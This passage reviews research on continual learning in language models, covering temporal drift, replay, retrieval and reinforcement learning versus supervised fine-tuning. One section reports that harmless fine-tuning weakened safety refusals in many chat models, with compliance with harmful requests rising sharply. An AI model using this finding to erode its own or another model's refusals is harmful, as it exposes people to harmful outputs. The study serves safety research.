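If the prompt contains no date, the model relies on its training data for the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with the words "In [year] there", using years from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probabilities of verbs in different tenses. If "were" is more probable after "In 2015 there" and "will" is more probable after "In 2030 there", the model's implied current year lies between 2015 and 2030. Across 13 models, the implied current year differed from the end of the training data, or *knowledge cutoff*, by 0.85 years on average. A model in use three years after its cutoff may therefore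 name the prime minister of three years ago. Adding today's date to the prompt doesn't supply facts from after the cutoff, and none of Dhingra and colleagues' models could predict the facts that changed after their training period.

### Eleven years of the web, month by month

The largest test of regular updates is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments draw on a pool of 2.9 trillion tokens from 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots date from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights first trains on 110 billion tokens from the earliest snapshot, then on the other 113 snapshots in order, with the remaining token budget split equally among them. In the larger runs, the total budget is 440 billion tokens, which leaves about 2.9 billion for each update.

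The alternative is to retrain from scratch about every two years on all the snapshots so far. Training seven models this way took 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continual run.

Li and colleagues tried two amounts of replay. The first took half of each update's text from the new snapshot and half from all the older ones. The second gave every snapshot so far an equal share, so by the last update the new text made up less than 1% of that update's tokens, or about 26 million. They also tried lowering the learning rate from one update to the next, so that later updates change the weights less.

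Each score is a model's average loss per token on web pages kept out of training, minus the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 snapshots. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.082 means that the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, is 8.5% higher than the reference model's. The columns average the scores over the whole sequence of models, with each model tested on text from before, during and after the month of its latest snapshot.

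| Method | Older text | Current text | Future text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half old text, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for each month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
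| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay again did far more than EWC to prevent forgetting. Training on a mix of half old and half new text, with a falling learning rate, scored nearly as well as periodic retraining on older text. It scored better on current text because the retrained models were often many months out of date. LwF scored the same as training on new text only, which suggests that the chosen penalty was too weak to have an effect. Li and colleagues tuned every method on the first ten updates only, as a real operator would have to.

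Continual training saves computation only if an up-to-date model is needed throughout the eleven years. Someone who needed just one model in July 2024 could have trained the reference model on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run used. When Li and colleagues gave the continually trained models the same number of tokens as the retrained ones, a gap remained.

#### Where old text gets in the way

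The best amount of replay varies by subject. The next table gives scores for current material on the same scale. The changed facts come from parts of Wikipedia that editors revised between two dates, and the unchanged facts from parts that stayed the same.

| Material | New text only | Half old text | Equal share for each month | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts in Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
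| Unchanged facts in Wikipedia | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

Replay slowed the learning of changed facts slightly and helped with facts that had stayed the same. The contrast is sharper between the programming libraries PyTorch and NumPy. PyTorch came out in 2016, so earlier web pages contain nothing about it, and replaying them leaves less training for newer pages. NumPy is much older, and the early snapshots cover it best. Mathematics hardly changes, and snapshots from before February 2016 were the most useful for it.

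Forgetting old web pages also harmed factual knowledge less than the first table might suggest. Even without replay, models often did best on Wikipedia facts after training on snapshots from years after the matching one, because later pages repeated the same facts. General ability changed little. On 22 standard tests, the model trained only on the first snapshot averaged 48.5%, the continually trained models between 48.8% and 50.1%, and the reference model 50.6%.

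None of these models received a page's date as input, so they had to handle both kinds of shift without task identity. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates in future work. The T5 results give some reason to expect that dates would let a model keep more old text without slowing the learning of changed facts.

### One update to an existing model

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, studied how a single update affects models that developers have already released. They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on at least 6 billion tokens of educational web pages from after each model's cutoff, then tested the models on questions about the news. Scores on questions from after the cutoff rose in five of the six models, by 0.043 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier questions also rose in five of the six, by 0.027. Average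 accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model.

The models also forgot a good deal, which these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions from before the cutoff, the most improved model, OLMo2-7B, changed 26% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons of models and settings, each extra correct answer gained was associated with losing about 0.6 previously correct ones. Some of the improvement on true-or-false questions probably has little to do with new facts, since OLMo2-7B gained more on questions from before the cutoff than after it. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was larger after the cutoff (5.8 points) than before it (2.0 points), as expected.

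Öncel and colleagues argue that forgetting was mild because 60% to 70% of the web addresses in a new crawl had appeared in earlier ones, so new data already contains a form of replay. This can't be the whole explanation, because *TiC-LM* also kept pages that reappeared from month to month, and its models still forgot older text when they trained only on new snapshots. However, *TiC-LM* updated its models 113 times instead of once, and measured how well they predicted whole pages, including style and formatting as well as facts.

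An update of this kind is only part of refreshing a chatbot. Öncel and colleagues updated raw models, then repeated the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The models kept the new knowledge after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

### From biomedical questions to tweets

Some studies change the subject of the text instead of its date. Muttakhiroh and Fevens (2025), in *Tackling Distribution Shift in LLM via KILO*, trained a small T5 model on Wikipedia text and then on four datasets in turn: biomedical questions, school-level science questions, tweets and news. After each dataset, KILO stores facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "insulin – used for – diabetes". When a new input mentions insulin, KILO retrieves this statement and adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to remember it. KILO also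 adds a penalty similar to LwF's.

| Measure | Fine-tuning baseline | KILO without the graph | KILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, biomedical | −6.2 | −1.9 | +7.2 |
| Backward transfer, science | −5.8 | −0.6 | +6.5 |
| Backward transfer, tweets | −4.5 | +1.2 | +8.5 |
| Forward transfer, average of four | 72.5 | 78.7 | 85.8 |

Forward transfer here means performance on a dataset before the model trains on it. By these figures, KILO prevented forgetting and even improved on earlier subjects, and the graph accounts for most of the difference. Muttakhiroh and Fevens also report a backward transfer of +7.9 for news, the last dataset, although no later training could have affected it. Their measure must therefore differ from the usual one in some way they don't explain, so the figures aren't comparable with those of other studies. They also leave out joint training and plain replay of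 old examples, the two comparisons that would show whether the graph is worth its extra complexity. The datasets mix answering questions with classifying tweets, so the task changes along with the subject.

### Looking things up instead of retraining

KILO keeps some knowledge outside the weights, and many deployed systems go further by not updating the weights at all. They use a search engine or a company's document store to find relevant text, then add it to the prompt. A model asked about the prime minister can then use this morning's news. This causes no forgetting because the weights don't change, and an editor can correct a fact by replacing a document. If the model accepts long enough prompts, a user can paste in a whole manual.

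*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, September 2025) described current models as "largely *static* once deployed". That was normal at the time, but it doesn't show whether any widely used model in late 2026 updates its weights continuously after release. Users may see similar changes in a product when the developer replaces the model with a new version, or when the system saves notes about a user and adds them to later prompts.

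Retrieval still depends on what the frozen model learned in training. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a question about which countries the 2020 hurricane season affected. A useful passage might say only that "Iota" caused damage in Nicaragua, and a model trained before 2020 wouldn't have learned that Iota was a hurricane, so it might not match the passage to the question. A model also has to detect that its answer may be out of date before it searches, which is harder if it treats the year of its cutoff as the present.

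Even a prompt of a million tokens would hold only about 0.03% of one monthly update in *TiC-LM*. Retrieval can supply a few missing facts, but the model would have to reread the documentation for a new programming library for every request, whereas it would need to be trained on it only once. Öncel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dai, Teehan and Ren, which found that models' accuracy on news questions fell faster after their cutoff and that the decline persisted with retrieval. The questions come from a forecasting benchmark, so the retrieved articles may not have contained the answers, which makes the result weaker evidence about looking up already published facts.

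### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

Companies often fine-tune a released model on their own examples, such as past conversations with customers. The developer has usually already trained the model to refuse harmful requests. During fine-tuning, these requests become an old domain that the new examples don't cover.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on eight chat models. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions, mostly with low-rank adaptation, using five harmless datasets and only 1,600 examples each time. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows some of the models.

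| Model and type of fine-tuning | Versions with weaker refusals | Compliance before | Compliance after, in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank | 9 of 15 | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 9 of 9 | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| Ministral-8B, low-rank | 9 of 15 | 24.3% | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B, low-rank | 4 of 15 | 7.3% | 18–24% |
| Qwen3-32B, low-rank | 9 of 15 | 2.1% | 13–22% |

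The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 low-rank versions of the seven main models, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left them intact. One possible reason is that training on general instructions rewards answering almost any request and so makes refusal less likely, much as training on new digits lowers the scores of old ones on Split MNIST. But the mathematics data contains no refusals either, so the similarity between the new prompts and ordinary user requests probably matters too.

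Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had forgotten which requests were harmful. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal features, then applied it to each fine-tuned version. At the end of the request, the probe separated the two groups at least 97% as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The information was still in the network, but it had less influence on the answer. A probe can't show which information a model uses, so this doesn't identify the exact cause, but it suggests that a repair should target the link between recognising harm and refusing rather than reteach the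 model what is harmful.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version compares several answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

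Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings for each. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill only with substantial losses on the unrelated tests, and these losses were largest when the new skill was mathematics.

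In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their tests of earlier abilities included two safety datasets, but they averaged these with the other tests, so the overall result doesn't show how well the models retained their refusals.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far the model's answers move from the original ones. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

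KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)], summing over possible answers y,

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p the new one's, on questions from the new task. They studied it with a version of MNIST in which a network has to name any digit that is even if the image is even, and any odd digit otherwise. Suppose that for an image of a 2 the original network gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "6" 0.1 and "3" 0.4. One new network gives them 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives 0.16, 0.80 and 0.04. Both choose an even digit 96% of the time, but the divergence is 0.64 for the first and 1.28 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends to find the first kind of solution, because it strengthens right answers the network already gives. Supervised training follows whatever labels it receives, and these may all say "6".

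The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the MNIST experiment and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the type of algorithm. Chen and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion. Supervised training greatly reduced forgetting when the model generated new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data, but not when all the answers came from the original model.

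Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the two methods on science questions. They found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's existing internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence didn't fully predict forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tests models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, and reports a negligible loss of instruction-following.

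Reinforcement learning can still make a model forget what it learned earlier in that training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the effective training data changes even when the list of questions stays fixed. If all eight of the model's answers to a question are right, every answer gets zero weight and the question drops out of training. The model then trains mainly on questions it sometimes gets wrong, and may forget how to answer the ones it had mastered.

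To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each test question, they recorded the model's best success rate so far and how much of it the model had since lost. On programming problems, a Llama model with 3 billion weights trained on the answers in their original order gained 41.8 points at its best but lost 12.4, a net gain of 29.4. With shuffled data, it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3, a net gain of 33.2. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, and lower final accuracy in four.

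Mixing earlier successes into the ordered training reduced the loss in all six cases. It also raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts by 0.7 to 7.2 points, although single-attempt accuracy fell slightly in three of the six cases. In reinforcement learning itself, the same replay reduced forgetting and gave similar or higher final accuracy. Replay here uses answers already generated during the run, so it requires no access to another organisation's data.
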